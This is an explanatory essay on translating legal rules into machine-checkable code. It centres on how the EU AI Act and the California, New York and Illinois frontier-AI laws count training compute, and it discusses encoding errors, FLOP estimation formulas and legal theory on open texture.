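# Translating legal AI rules into machine-checkable tests, and the errors that result

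## Turning a legal rule into a test a machine can run

Most laws are written as text, and a person decides whether they apply. Some legal rules can also run as software that takes the facts of a case and returns an answer, such as the tax someone owes or whether a family qualifies for a benefit. Laws on advanced AI have given this old technique a new use, because several of them impose duties based on the amount of arithmetic used to train an AI model. Some proposals would have software, or the computer chips themselves, check that amount automatically.

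A simple rule might require developers to report any training run above 10^26 operations. An operation is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication, and a training run is the process in which computers adjust a model's internal numbers until the model performs well. The number 10^26 is a 1 followed by 26 zeros, and California's SB 53 uses it to define a "frontier model". Even though the rule contains a number, a computer cannot check it until someone chooses an interpretation, writes it as a condition that is either true or false, and connects each variable in that condition to a source of facts.

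### Choosing an interpretation

The sentence leaves several questions open. A developer might train a model for two months, stop, and resume in the autumn on new data, which could be one run or two. A run might crash and restart from a saved copy, repeating some of the work. If one company designs the model and another owns the machines, either might be "the developer". A lawyer can leave these questions until a case raises them, but a programmer has to settle them when writing the program, because any result it returns will depend on how they were answered.

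*The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986), the first landmark in the field, translated a large part of a 1981 statute into Prolog, a programming language based on formal logic. The Act made certain children citizens without stating when their citizenship began. Later sections depended on that date, so the programmers added one, using birth for most children and the day of discovery for abandoned newborns. They conceded that the Act pointed to birth for foundlings too, but chose the day of discovery because nobody could expect to know a foundling's exact date of birth.

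Other programmers might have chosen differently. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) reports that legally trained coders who worked on the Australian Copyright Act produced different versions unless they had first agreed on the key terms. The rest of this example assumes that a run includes all training from the first step to the last, including restarts, and that the developer is the company directing the work.

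### Writing the predicate

A predicate is a condition that comes out true or false for a given case. In the style of the 1986 program, the opening rule becomes:

```
D must report R
   if R is a training run
   and D is the developer of R
   and R used N operations
   and N is greater than 10^26
```

D, R and N are variables, and the whole is an encoding, meaning a version of a legal rule in a formal or programming language. Prolog works backwards through it. To find out whether a company must report, it searches for conditions that would establish the duty, then for conditions that would establish those, and so on. In the nationality program, this process ended in terms that the Act did not define. Some were concrete, such as a place of birth, and others were vague, such as "good character" or "reasonable excuse". Sergot and colleagues handled the vague terms in the simplest way, by assuming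 that they applied and qualifying the answer, as in "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character".

An encoding can also go wrong when every word of the rule is clear. Under the Act, an abandoned newborn counts as the child of a qualifying parent unless someone shows the contrary. Prolog, however, treats "not" as "cannot be shown". When both parents are unknown, neither can be shown to qualify, so a straightforward encoding treats both as unqualified and denies the child the citizenship that the Act was supposed to give. Sergot and colleagues noticed the error and had the program prompt its user for the negative facts instead of inferring them.

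If a program applying the opening rule treats whatever it cannot prove as false, it will find no duty to report when no record of N exists. A developer could then avoid the duty by keeping no log.

### Connecting the variables to facts

The nationality program could settle a condition in five ways: by applying another rule, looking up stored data, doing a calculation, asking the user, or asking an expert. All five could be used in the AI example. Another definition in the law might settle what a training run is, a register might identify the developer, and a lawyer may have to decide a disputed case. The difficult variable is N. The developer, who is the user here, can declare it, or someone can calculate it from the number of chips, how long they ran and their average speed.

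Suppose that 30,000 chips work for 100 days, each performing 4 × 10^14 operations per second. A hundred days contain 8.64 × 10^6 seconds, so

30,000 × (4 × 10^14) × (8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 1.04 × 10^26

and the developer must report. If the true average speed was 5 percent lower, the total drops to about 0.99 × 10^26 and the duty disappears. The code is identical in both cases. What changed is a figure that somebody fed into it.

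### Rules as code

Every bank, employer and welfare office that automates a legal duty goes through these steps on its own, and each may make different choices. Rules as code is the idea that government should do this work once. A New Zealand government team coined the term, and the fullest early account is *Cracking the Code* (Mohun and Roberts, 2020), a working paper for the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Mohun and Roberts define it as a government publishing an official version of its rules that computers can run, alongside the text that people read. Putting statutes online is not enough, because a computer can search a web page of legislation but cannot work out from it whether someone is entitled to a rebate.

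Most projects so far have translated existing law. A more ambitious approach is for drafters, policy officials and programmers to write the text and the code together, so that a problem in one can lead to a change in the other. One reason to prefer this comes from a three-week trial in New Zealand in 2018, in which a mixed team tried to encode two existing statutes, one on rebates of local property tax and one on holidays. The team found the work difficult where the drafters had not planned for code. Jersey's Legislative Drafting Office adds in *Computer-Readable Legislation Project* (2026) that encoding always turns up logical mistakes. A drafter can fix these before enactment, but fixing them afterwards usually takes a court or an amendment. Writing text and code together is a slower way to encode the statute book, since the coded part grows only as new laws pass.

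Mohun and Roberts expect several benefits. Fewer translations leave fewer chances to lose a policy's intent, and a single official version should make decisions more consistent. Open code lets outsiders inspect how an agency applies a rule. Officials can also simulate a reform before enacting it, which was the original purpose of OpenFisca, an open-source French model of tax and benefit law. They cite an estimate by the consultancy Deloitte that administering and complying with government rules costs Australia $94 billion, but nobody has shown how much of this cost official code would remove.

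In 2020 they knew of no government that had adopted the approach on a large scale. They could not say what legal status the code should have, or whether the state is liable when a company follows official code that contains a mistake. Some critics reject official code on principle. Everyday words were also a problem because "income", "month" and "year" mean different things in different statutes. Drafting offices reported that several attempts to standardise such vocabulary had been intensely difficult.

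The approach works best for prescriptive rules, which leave little discretion, such as eligibility conditions and calculations. Australian commentators likewise hold that a provision calling for judgement needs a human decision-maker, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). Only the number in the 10^26 rule is prescriptive, though much of the rule's appeal is that all of it seems to be. Someone had to use some judgement to interpret "training run" and "developer" before the program could use them.

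In 2020, no tool could turn a statute into code without human help. Language models now produce usable drafts. *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which evaluators judged 60 percent of GPT-4's structured versions of legislation to be as good as manual ones or better. They judged the other 40 percent to be worse, so someone still has to check every version.

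Rules as Code has moved unevenly from trials towards regular use. In April 2025, *Rules as Code for a More Transparent and Efficient Global Economy* (Rapson, McLaughlin et al., 2025) urged the G7 countries to adopt it. In Australia, 13 agencies built 16 prototypes over 18 months in 2024 and 2025, and GovCMS, the federal government's web-publishing service, now offers the technique to agencies as a standard feature (GovCMS, *Rules as Code (RaC)*). A congress of 250 people received a multi-year European action plan in March 2026, according to the Dutch government's *Presentation of Rules as Code action plan* (Digital Government, 2026). Germany's federal, state and local governments plan a three-year trial from early 2027, according to *Gesetze als Programmcode* (Hesse, 2026). Researchers have also built programming languages specifically for statutes, including Catala in France.

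These figures count prototypes and participants, and are little evidence of how often the code gets the law right. Some projects are also short of money. Jersey's lost its dedicated funding in mid-2025 and continues with the help of volunteers. Jersey's Legislative Drafting Office also observes that much of the movement has shifted from writing new law in two forms to encoding old law, where mistakes are hardest to repair.

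### The computing terms behind the number

The operations in the opening rule run on chips that perform many arithmetic steps at once, and a large data centre links thousands of these chips. Lawyers and engineers often write FLOP, for floating-point operation, where the rule says "operation". Floating-point is the format computers use to store numbers with fractional parts.

Developers usually build a model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text or other data in an enormous collection. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, more selective set, such as examples of good answers to questions. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure grades the attempts, and training makes the behavior that led to high scores more likely.

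Inference means running a model to get output from it, without changing its internal numbers. A chatbot uses inference to answer a customer's question, but training can depend on inference too. In reinforcement learning, the model has to produce attempts before anything can grade them. Synthetic data is training material that a model has generated, so producing it also requires inference. Whoever encodes the rule must decide whether N includes the operations used to produce those attempts and that material.

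Distillation raises a similar question. A developer trains one model, usually a smaller one, to imitate the output of another. The small model can acquire much of the large one's ability with a fraction of the operations, but most of the arithmetic was done in an earlier run, possibly at a different company. AI laws differ on which of these operations they count.

An attestation is a statement about a chip's state or activity, signed by the chip, that others can check. In principle, it could supply part of N without anyone having to trust the developer's word. The signature shows which chip produced the statement and that nobody has altered it since. The statement can establish whether the chip was training a model only if the chip can distinguish training from other work.

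### Ways for the test to fail

A wrong answer from such a program can have quite different causes, and it helps to have fixed names for them.

| Term | Meaning | Example from the opening rule |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding error | The code states a different rule from the legal text. | A programmer types 10^25 in place of 10^26. |
| Measurement error | The code states the right rule but receives a wrong fact. | The log misses a week of training, and N comes out too low. |
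| Proxy error | The code matches the text, but the test in the text misses cases that the law's authors wanted to reach, or catches others. | A developer distils a highly capable model with 10^24 operations and owes no report. |
| Unevaluable term | No available data or procedure gives true or false for a legal term. | The legislature adds "unless the developer has taken reasonable care". |
| Divergence | Code and legal text give different answers in the same case, from the start or after one of them changes. | An amendment lowers the threshold to 10^25, and the program still tests for 10^26. |

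These errors also have different remedies. A programmer can correct an encoding error, and better instruments or records reduce measurement error. Neither remedy fixes a proxy error, because the program is already applying the law as it stands, and only the legislature can change the law. For an unevaluable term, the software can give a qualified answer, as the 1986 program did. For example, it can report that the duty applies unless the developer took reasonable care, and leave a person to decide whether the developer did. Divergence can result from an encoding error, but a correct encoding will also diverge from the law if the legislature amends the text or a court reinterprets it and nobody updates the code.

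### Code that advises, reports or blocks

How much harm an error does depends on what the program's answer triggers. In *The impact of code-driven legal technologies*, Diver points out that technologies differ in the force they exert on people. Some suggest a course of action, some guide people in ways they can resist, and some limit from the outset what people can do. A program for the opening rule could fall anywhere on this scale.

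Code that advises would be something like a web form. The developer enters the planned number of chips and days, learns that a report is probably due, and can still ask a lawyer. Jersey's Legislative Drafting Office wants rules as code to stay close to this advisory end, with computers leading officials to the questions they have to decide and leaving the decisions to them. Code that reports would run in the data centre and send the regulator a notice once the count passed 10^26. A false notice takes some of both sides' time, but a person reads it before anything else happens. A missing notice is worse, because the regulator may never learn that the count passed the threshold.

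Code that blocks would halt the chips at 10^26 operations until a permit arrived. Jersey's drafters compare a law against speeding with a speed limiter in every car. They argue that if nobody could tamper with the limiters, the state would need a law requiring them but no offence of speeding. An ordinary statute attaches a legal effect to certain conditions, and a court decides any dispute over whether those conditions hold. A block takes effect before anyone can raise that dispute. If the program had overestimated the chips' speed by 5 percent, as in the calculation above, it would stop a lawful run and leave 30,000 chips idle while the developer tried to prove that the run was lawful.

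## How AI laws define a frontier model and count training compute

The invented reporting rule contained one number and left the programmer to decide what to count towards it. Programmers now face the same task under four enacted laws. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and statutes in California, New York and Illinois do so above 10^26. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include an annex on how to calculate the total, while each of the American statutes has only one sentence on the subject.

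### Which version to encode

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 introduced the US compute threshold, requiring developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. By then, California's legislature had put the 10^26 threshold into SB 1047, a safety bill that also required the computing to cost more than $100 million. The bill set separate thresholds for fine-tuning of 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Its successor, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It kept the 10^26 threshold but dropped the cost requirements and the separate threshold for fine-tuning.

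The law that Governor Hochul signed in New York in December 2025 covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing. According to a client alert on JD Supra, which republishes law firms' notes, it also covered models distilled from those at a cost above $5 million. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that an amendment of 27 March 2026 removed the cost threshold and the distillation clause and adopted California's definition almost word for word. Illinois enacted a similar law on 6 July 2026. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027, so of the three, only California's is in force in December 2026.

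Lawyers can lose track of such changes too. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a July comparison of the three states, gives New York's repealed test, including its $100 million cost threshold. Code based on that summary would wrongly exempt a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations for $80 million, which the amended law covers. Confusing "and" with "or" can cause a similar error. Another bill before the Illinois General Assembly, not the one that passed, defined a frontier model as one with more than 10^26 operations *or* more than $100 million in computing costs, while New York's first text required both.

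The EU has also amended its text through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which became applicable on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). The EU has postponed the rules for some high-risk AI systems until December 2027 and August 2028, but Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported that enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models would begin on time. In February, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the compute threshold among the Commission's plans for the year. The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, which does not require a new statute.

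Mayer Brown dates the guidelines on general-purpose models to 18 July 2026, but the Commission's own document is dated 18 July 2025. The later date could be an error or refer to a new edition. Anyone encoding the rule should record the 10^25 figure in the July 2025 guidelines with its date, and check it against the consolidated Act before relying on it.

### A presumption in Europe, a definition in the states

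The AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently do a wide range of tasks. Since no program can check that directly, the Commission offers an indicative criterion that a model meets if it was trained with more than 10^23 operations and can generate language, or generate images or video from text. The Commission allows exceptions in both directions. A model trained with 10^24 operations solely to transcribe speech meets the criterion, but it is not a general-purpose model if transcription is all it does well. A very capable model trained with fewer than 10^23 operations can still be a general-purpose model.

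The heavier duties apply to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". Under Article 51(1), a model is in this class if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission designates it. The compute threshold appears only in Article 51(2), under which a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 operations.

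A provider, roughly the company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market, can contest that presumption. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the compute threshold, or of learning that it will, and can attach evidence that the model is less capable than its training compute suggests. The provider's duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission will not accept the argument that safety measures have dealt with the risk. A program for Article 51 can calculate whether the presumption arises, but it also needs two inputs that only the Commission can supply: whether it has accepted a rebuttal and whether it has designated the model.

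California's test is simpler. SB 53, as reproduced on the legal-research site Counsel Stack, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A foundation model is trained on broad data, designed for generality and adaptable to many tasks. The definition has no rebuttal procedure, so a foundation model that exceeds the threshold is a frontier model even if it is mediocre. Most of the demanding duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", meaning one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same compute threshold, three-part test for a foundation model and revenue threshold.

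### What goes into the European count

Recital 111, in the AI Act's explanatory preamble, extends the cumulative total to any work before deployment that is "intended to enhance" what the model can do. Its examples include fine-tuning and producing synthetic data as well as pre-training. The European Commission considered a complete list impossible because methods change too quickly. The general rule in its guidelines is to count all computation that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

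| Activity | Counted? | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Updating the model's parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts | Yes | Covers every stage of training |
| Generating synthetic data that is not public | Yes | Includes samples that the developer later discards |
| Training other weights that the developer merges into the model or starts from | Yes | "Weights" is another name for parameters |
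| Generating synthetic data that is public | No | It may be indistinguishable from other public data |
| Evaluations and red-teaming (staged attacks that look for weaknesses) | No | They diagnose the model and do not improve it |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments | No | They help only through what people learn from them |
| Training the parent model used in distillation | No | Applies even if parent and child are the same model |
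| Training reward models and value functions | No | These auxiliary models help to score the main model's attempts |
| Recalculating intermediate results to save memory | No | The work repeats earlier operations |

Several of these distinctions are hard to make from a chip's records. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the annex counts the work behind all 100. If a data-generation experiment fails and the developer discards all the samples, none of the work counts. The chips do the same work in both cases, but whether it counts depends on the developer's later decision, and keeping even one sample can be enough to count the work behind all 100.

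How a developer uses another model can cause a similar jump in the count. A developer who starts from the model's weights must add all the compute used to train them, but one who trains on its outputs adds none of that compute. The compute used to generate the outputs does seem to count if they stay private. The annex does not name the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning, but the general rule should include them because they contribute to the model's capabilities.

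The rules also leave unclear when to stop counting. The recital covers compute used up to deployment, but in its guidelines the Commission treats everything the provider later does to a model as part of the same model's lifecycle, and expects providers to track total compute throughout. A program that reset its count at each release would follow one reading of the recital but contradict the guidelines.

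#### The definition that looks circular

Paragraph 118 of the guidelines defines "training compute" as the computation that directly contributes to parameter updates if a model does not have systemic risk, and as the larger cumulative total if it does. A developer apparently has to know whether the model has systemic risk to choose a count, but needs the count to determine whether it has systemic risk. If a programmer encoded the two definitions as a simple either/or, the function would call itself forever.

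The paragraph prevents this by also applying the cumulative total "for the purpose of assessing whether" the model has systemic risk. A program should therefore first compare the cumulative total with 10^25. If the model is not in the systemic-risk class, the program then uses the narrower count for the other tests, such as the 10^23 criterion. The paragraph also takes some effort to find because an earlier passage sends readers to paragraph 115 for the definition, and that paragraph is about enforcement dates.

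### Two formulas and a 30 percent margin

The annex describes two ways to estimate the total and lets providers use others. One starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

C is the training compute, N the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H each chip's peak speed in operations per second and U the fraction of that peak that the chips achieved on average. For an image model that took 200,000 chip-hours, the annex assumes a peak of 3 × 10^14 operations per second and 50 percent utilisation:

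200,000 × 3,600 × (3 × 10^14) × 0.5 ≈ 1.1 × 10^23

The annex rounds this to 10^23, which is the threshold for general-purpose models. At 40 percent utilisation, the same chip-hours would give about 8.6 × 10^22, below the threshold.

The other method starts from the model's design. For many language models,

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The 6 comes from the arithmetic of training. In the forward pass, when the model makes a prediction, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as many operations, so the sum is 2 + 4 = 6. One of the annex's examples has 600 million parameters and 36 trillion tokens, which gives about 1.3 × 10^23.

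The methods can give different totals for the same run. Developers often save memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them during the backward pass. Recalculating everything adds roughly one forward pass, bringing the total to about 8 × P × D. A counter that recorded every operation on the chip would then read a third too high under the EU rules. The annex counts all operations equally regardless of precision, so an operation on 8-bit numbers counts as much as one on 16-bit numbers.

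The annex limits the second formula to some large, "dense" models, in which every token passes through all the parameters. In many current models, each token passes through only some of them, so using the full P would overstate C. The annex's test for "large" also appears to contain a mistake. It compares the number of parameters with one twelfth of the number of tokens in the context, the stretch of text that a model processes at once. The 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues that the annex cites instead compares the model's width with that figure. Width is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token inside the network. For a context of a million tokens, one twelfth is about 83,000. Practically every language model has more parameters than that, but widths are usually far smaller. A program that followed the annex literally would therefore apply the formula to long-context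 training, where it undercounts compute.

Whatever method a provider chooses, its estimate of training compute must be accurate, in the provider's best judgement, to within 30 percent of the reported figure. The provider gives the figure to two significant digits and documents its assumptions. The Commission allows this margin partly because the provider makes the first estimate before training starts, when it knows only its plans.

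### A model that lands on both sides of the line

Suppose that a developer trains a language model with 100 billion parameters on 12 trillion tokens. The second formula gives

6 × (100 × 10^9) × (12 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^24

Fine-tuning adds 1 × 10^24 operations. The developer also used 4 × 10^24 operations to generate private synthetic data, and kept a tenth of the samples.

| Way of counting the synthetic data | Synthetic data | Total | Above 10^25? |
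|---|---|---|---|
| All samples | 4 × 10^24 | 1.22 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Only the samples kept | 0.4 × 10^24 | 8.6 × 10^24 | No |

The annex requires the total in the first row, so the presumption applies and the developer has to notify the Commission. A programmer who had read only Article 51 and the recital could easily have written code that calculates the second row's total, since the discarded samples never reached the model. If the developer had published the synthetic data, the annex, read literally, would leave out the whole 4 × 10^24, and the total would fall to 8.2 × 10^24 without any change to the model.

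The 30 percent margin makes the case harder to check from outside. With a reported 9.0 × 10^24, the true total could be anywhere from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25, which is a range that includes values on both sides of the threshold. The range around a reported 9.4 × 10^24 contains both totals in the table. The margin does not entitle a developer to leave out discarded samples, because the estimate has to reflect the developer's best judgement of the correct total. But a program that received only the reported number would return "below the threshold" whichever total was correct. Someone would have to read the documented assumptions to find the omission.

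### When another company modifies the model

Companies often fine-tune models that others have built. The European Commission regards such a company as the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For the model in the example, this threshold is about 4.1 × 10^24, a third of 1.22 × 10^25. A company that exceeded it would take on the systemic-risk duties for the modified model, including notification. In its published FAQ, the Commission says it expects most fine-tuning to stay below the threshold.

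If a modifier does not know how much computation went into the original model and cannot estimate it, the guidelines instead use a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is 3.3 × 10^24 operations if the original has systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 if it does not. Whether the modifier counts as a provider can therefore depend on what it knows. A company that used 3.6 × 10^24 operations to modify the example model would not be a provider if it knew the original total, but would be one if it did not.

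The effect is much larger for a model without systemic risk. If the developer had used no synthetic data, the model's total training compute would be 8.2 × 10^24 FLOP, and a modifier who knew or could estimate that total could use up to about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP before becoming a provider. A modifier who could not would become a provider after 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, about 80 times less compute. An encoding needs a variable for the original total and another for whether the modifier could have known or estimated it.

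The criterion applies to each modifier separately. If three companies modified the same model in turn, each using 30 percent of the original's training compute, none would become a provider based on compute alone.

### The example under the state laws

At 1.22 × 10^25 operations, the example model is far below the American threshold, and none of the three states would treat it as a frontier model. If the developer scales everything up tenfold, the model exceeds the threshold only if the compute used to generate synthetic data counts. Pre-training and fine-tuning then take 8.2 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold, and generating synthetic data adds 4 × 10^25, for a total of 1.22 × 10^26.

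All three statutes count the original training run together with the developer's later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications". They do not mention compute used to generate synthetic data. A regulator could argue that this compute counts, because the list only gives things the total "shall include" and a developer who generates training data is using computing power to train the model. The developer could reply that the legislature listed stages of training, and producing data is not one of them. Both readings are reasonable, and they lead to code that gives opposite answers. The statutes also contain no formula, no margin of error and no rule on failed experiments or reward models. Cooley notes that New York's financial regulator has broad power to make rules under the act, so it could settle such questions there. California's law gives no regulator similar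 power.

Fine-tuning by another company can make it unclear who counts as a "frontier developer". If a small firm downloads the scaled-up model and fine-tunes it with 10^23 operations, the modified version's total includes the original run. Assuming the original passes 10^26, the modified version is plausibly a frontier model too. Whether the firm is a frontier developer depends on the state. In California and New York, a developer must be someone who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the specification, and the firm used only a thousandth of that amount. The firm is therefore probably not a frontier developer in those states, though the specification does include the original run.

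Illinois' wording offers less protection. It defines a frontier developer as a person who "trains, or initiates the training of, a frontier model using computing power that meets" the specification. "Using computing power" could refer to the compute this firm used or to all the compute used over the model's history. The EU's answer is much easier to compute, since 10^23 is far below a third of the original model's total. SB 1047 also set a number for this case.

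### A distilled copy

Now suppose that the original developer distils a smaller model from its 1.22 × 10^25 one. The copy has 10 billion parameters and learns from 10 trillion tokens that the large model wrote. Training it takes

6 × (10 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^12) = 6 × 10^23

operations. Producing the text takes only forward passes through the large model, at about 2 operations per parameter per token:

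2 × (100 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^12) = 2 × 10^24

If the text stays private, the copy's cumulative total in the EU is 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, because the annex leaves out the large model's own training. This total is too low for the copy to be presumed to have high-impact capabilities. Adding the large model's training would bring it to about 1.5 × 10^25, above the 10^25 threshold for that presumption. The copy is still a general-purpose model, since even the narrower count of 6 × 10^23 exceeds 10^23.

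The guidelines can also be read to give another result, so an encoder would have to choose between the readings. The Commission lists distillation among the techniques that make it hard to say where one model ends and another begins. It responds by treating whatever the provider develops "downstream" of a large pre-training run as the same model. A distilled copy from the same company might therefore share the large model's classification regardless of its own compute count. But a copy with new parameters and its own training looks more like a new model, and excluding parent models from the count would achieve little if every copy inherited its parent's status.

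The distilled copy is not a frontier model in any of the three states, even if the original model is. The amended texts list fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but not distillation, and 6 × 10^23 operations is less than a hundredth of the threshold. The first version of New York's law would have covered a distilled copy of a frontier model once the compute cost exceeded $5 million. A program checking that clause would have needed a record of which model each copy was distilled from, which a count of operations does not include.

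| Question | EU | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| What does the number do? | Above 10^25, raises a presumption that the provider can contest | Above 10^26, makes a foundation model a frontier model |
| Which arithmetic counts? | Floating-point operations | Integer or floating-point operations |
| Does the developer's own fine-tuning count? | Yes | Yes |
| When does another company's fine-tuning make it responsible? | Above a third of the original compute | No separate threshold |
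| Does synthetic data count? | Yes, unless it is public | Not stated |
| Does a distillation parent's training count? | No | Not stated |
| How accurate must the estimate be? | Within 30 percent | Not stated |

The difference in which arithmetic the laws count could also matter, because chips can do some of a model's work on whole numbers instead of floating-point ones. A program that follows the statutory wording would count whole-number operations under the state laws but not under the AI Act.

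### Reading the number and its unit

All these thresholds are total numbers of operations, not rates like a chip's speed. The abbreviations are easy to confuse because engineers write FLOPs for operations and FLOPS for operations per second. A law firm's 2025 summary of the EU rules wrongly described the measure as operations "per second".

The rule would practically never apply if the threshold were read as a rate instead of a total. Chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 operations per second, the speed in the opening example, can reach 10^25 operations in total if enough of them run for long enough, but performing 10^25 operations *every second* would take 25 billion of them at once. A program that compared a data center's speed with the threshold would therefore report that no duty applied to any developer in the world. Storing a unit with each number prevents the mistake, because the program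 can then reject any comparison between operations and operations per second. In the hardware formula, the seconds in L cancel the "per second" in H, which leaves a total number of operations.

The 2023 executive order set its reporting threshold for models as a total, 10^26 operations, and its threshold for computing clusters as a rate, a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster with exactly that capacity, running at full speed, would complete 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or less than 12 days.

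Even copying the 10²⁶ threshold into a program can introduce errors. The New York State Senate's online text has "10º26", with a stray symbol before the exponent. Plain text extracted from the Illinois General Assembly's version has "1026", because the superscript formatting is lost. Software that read this as 1,026 would classify almost any foundation model as a frontier model.

### Conditions without a number

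The count of operations settles only part of each definition. A full encoding also has to deal with conditions such as these:

| Condition | Where it applies | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| "designed for generality of output" | All three states | Whether the model is a foundation model |
| "trained on a broad data set" and "adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks" | All three states | The same |
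| "material modifications" | All three states | Which later computing enters the total |
| "intends to use" | California and New York | Whether a developer has duties before reaching 10^26 |
| Control of another company, "directly or indirectly" | All three states | Whose revenue counts towards $500 million |
| Development, deployment or operation "in whole or in part" in the state | New York | Whether the act applies to the model |
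| Academic research by an accredited New York college or university | New York | Whether an exemption applies |
| "significant generality" | EU | Whether the model is general-purpose |
| Capabilities that match or exceed the most advanced models | EU | Whether the model has high-impact capabilities |
| Making the model available on the EU market | EU | Whether the company is a provider |

Some of the conditions other than compute can be checked against records. Accounts and company registers can usually establish revenue and control, and contracts and server logs can show whether a model was deployed in New York. Deciding whether a model fits the description of a foundation model takes more judgement, and a model that doesn't fit is not covered, however much compute it used. Suppose a laboratory uses 2 × 10^26 operations to train a model on protein sequences, and the model can only predict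 protein structures. Its training compute is twice the threshold, but it probably fails the requirements for broad data and general output, so none of the state laws would cover it. The 2023 order would have covered it, because its threshold was 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

The European Commission reads the EU's comparison with the most advanced models as one that changes over time, not as a fixed level of capability. A provider could therefore fail one year to show that its model falls short of the most advanced, then succeed later with the same model and compute count because competitors had moved ahead. A program would need a current ranking of the world's models, and someone would have to decide how far down the ranking "most advanced" extends.

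The words "intends to use" matter most at the start of a training run. On the first day of a run planned for 2 × 10^26 operations, the log shows almost no compute, but a developer in California or New York can already be a frontier developer because of what it intends. No log can establish that intent. Illinois left those words out but kept "initiates the training of", so a company that has just started such a run may still be covered there. In the EU, the Commission expects providers to estimate the cumulative total before the large pre-training run begins, and to notify it if the estimate passes 10^25 operations. A program can read that estimate, but the developer writes it and can change the plan afterward.

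## What theory says about terms that cannot be evaluated

Conditions such as "designed for generality of output" are hard to encode because it can be unclear which cases they cover, a problem legal philosophers discussed long before compute thresholds existed. In 1958 the British philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule banning vehicles from a public park. The rule plainly bans cars, but Hart doubted that the word "vehicle" could settle whether it also bans bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. In *The Concept of Law* (1961) he called this uncertainty open texture. Bench-Capon and Visser, in *Open Texture and Ontologies in Legal Information Systems*, quote his contrast between "a core of settled meaning" and a "penumbra of debatable cases".

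Hart attributed open texture to two limits of human lawmakers. They cannot foresee every combination of facts, so they have not decided what they want in the cases they failed to foresee. People who ban cars to keep a park quiet have not yet weighed that quiet against a child's pleasure in an electric toy car. A longer definition does not solve the problem, because it also consists of general words. Hart concluded that nobody can apply the rule by deduction in the penumbra, and a judge has to choose.

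Programmers usually handle terms that a machine cannot evaluate by limiting the program to easy cases or by asking the user to settle every doubtful word. Bench-Capon and Visser find neither satisfactory. Sorting the easy cases from the hard ones takes legal judgement, and a program that leaves doubtful words to its user only works out the consequences of the user's own decisions.

Even the core may be less settled than Hart supposed. Lon Fuller, an American legal philosopher, replied in 1958 with the example of local patriots who want to mount a working army truck in the park as a war memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but it is far from obvious that the ban should keep it out. A similar case could arise under California's AI law. A research group that repeated a 10^26 run only to check another developer's reported total, and then deleted the model, would probably fit the law's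 definition of a frontier developer, even though no word in that definition would seem unclear.

### Leith's attack and the reply

The program that encoded the British Nationality Act became the main target of critics who thought such difficulties would defeat any attempt to encode law. In *Fundamental Errors in Legal Logic Programming* (1986), Philip Leith, a computer scientist who had moved to a law school, accused its makers of having a muddled view of the legal process. According to Gordon's *An Abductive Theory of Legal Issues* (1990), Leith's boldest claim was that there are no clear cases, because courts have decided apparently clear ones in unexpected ways. Leith also objected that judges interpret legislation in a social setting, which a list of if-then rules leaves out. Diver makes the related point that a legal rule needs interpreting whenever someone applies it, whereas self-executing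 code acts without that step.

Leith (2010), in *The Rise and Fall of the Legal Expert System*, repeats a third objection, that logicians dispute whether the formal "if" matches the English one. This is the weakest of the three. The formal "if" is odd because it makes a conditional true whenever its first half is false. But Prolog draws a rule's conclusion only after establishing its conditions, so this oddity does not lead it to classify anyone as a citizen by mistake. Leith also wrongly calls the formal conditional a "counterfactual", which is a statement about what would have happened in other circumstances. The Act does contain counterfactuals, covering people who would have become citizens if they had not died. Sergot and colleagues handled these by writing separate rules for the living and the dead, and described the work as extremely tedious.

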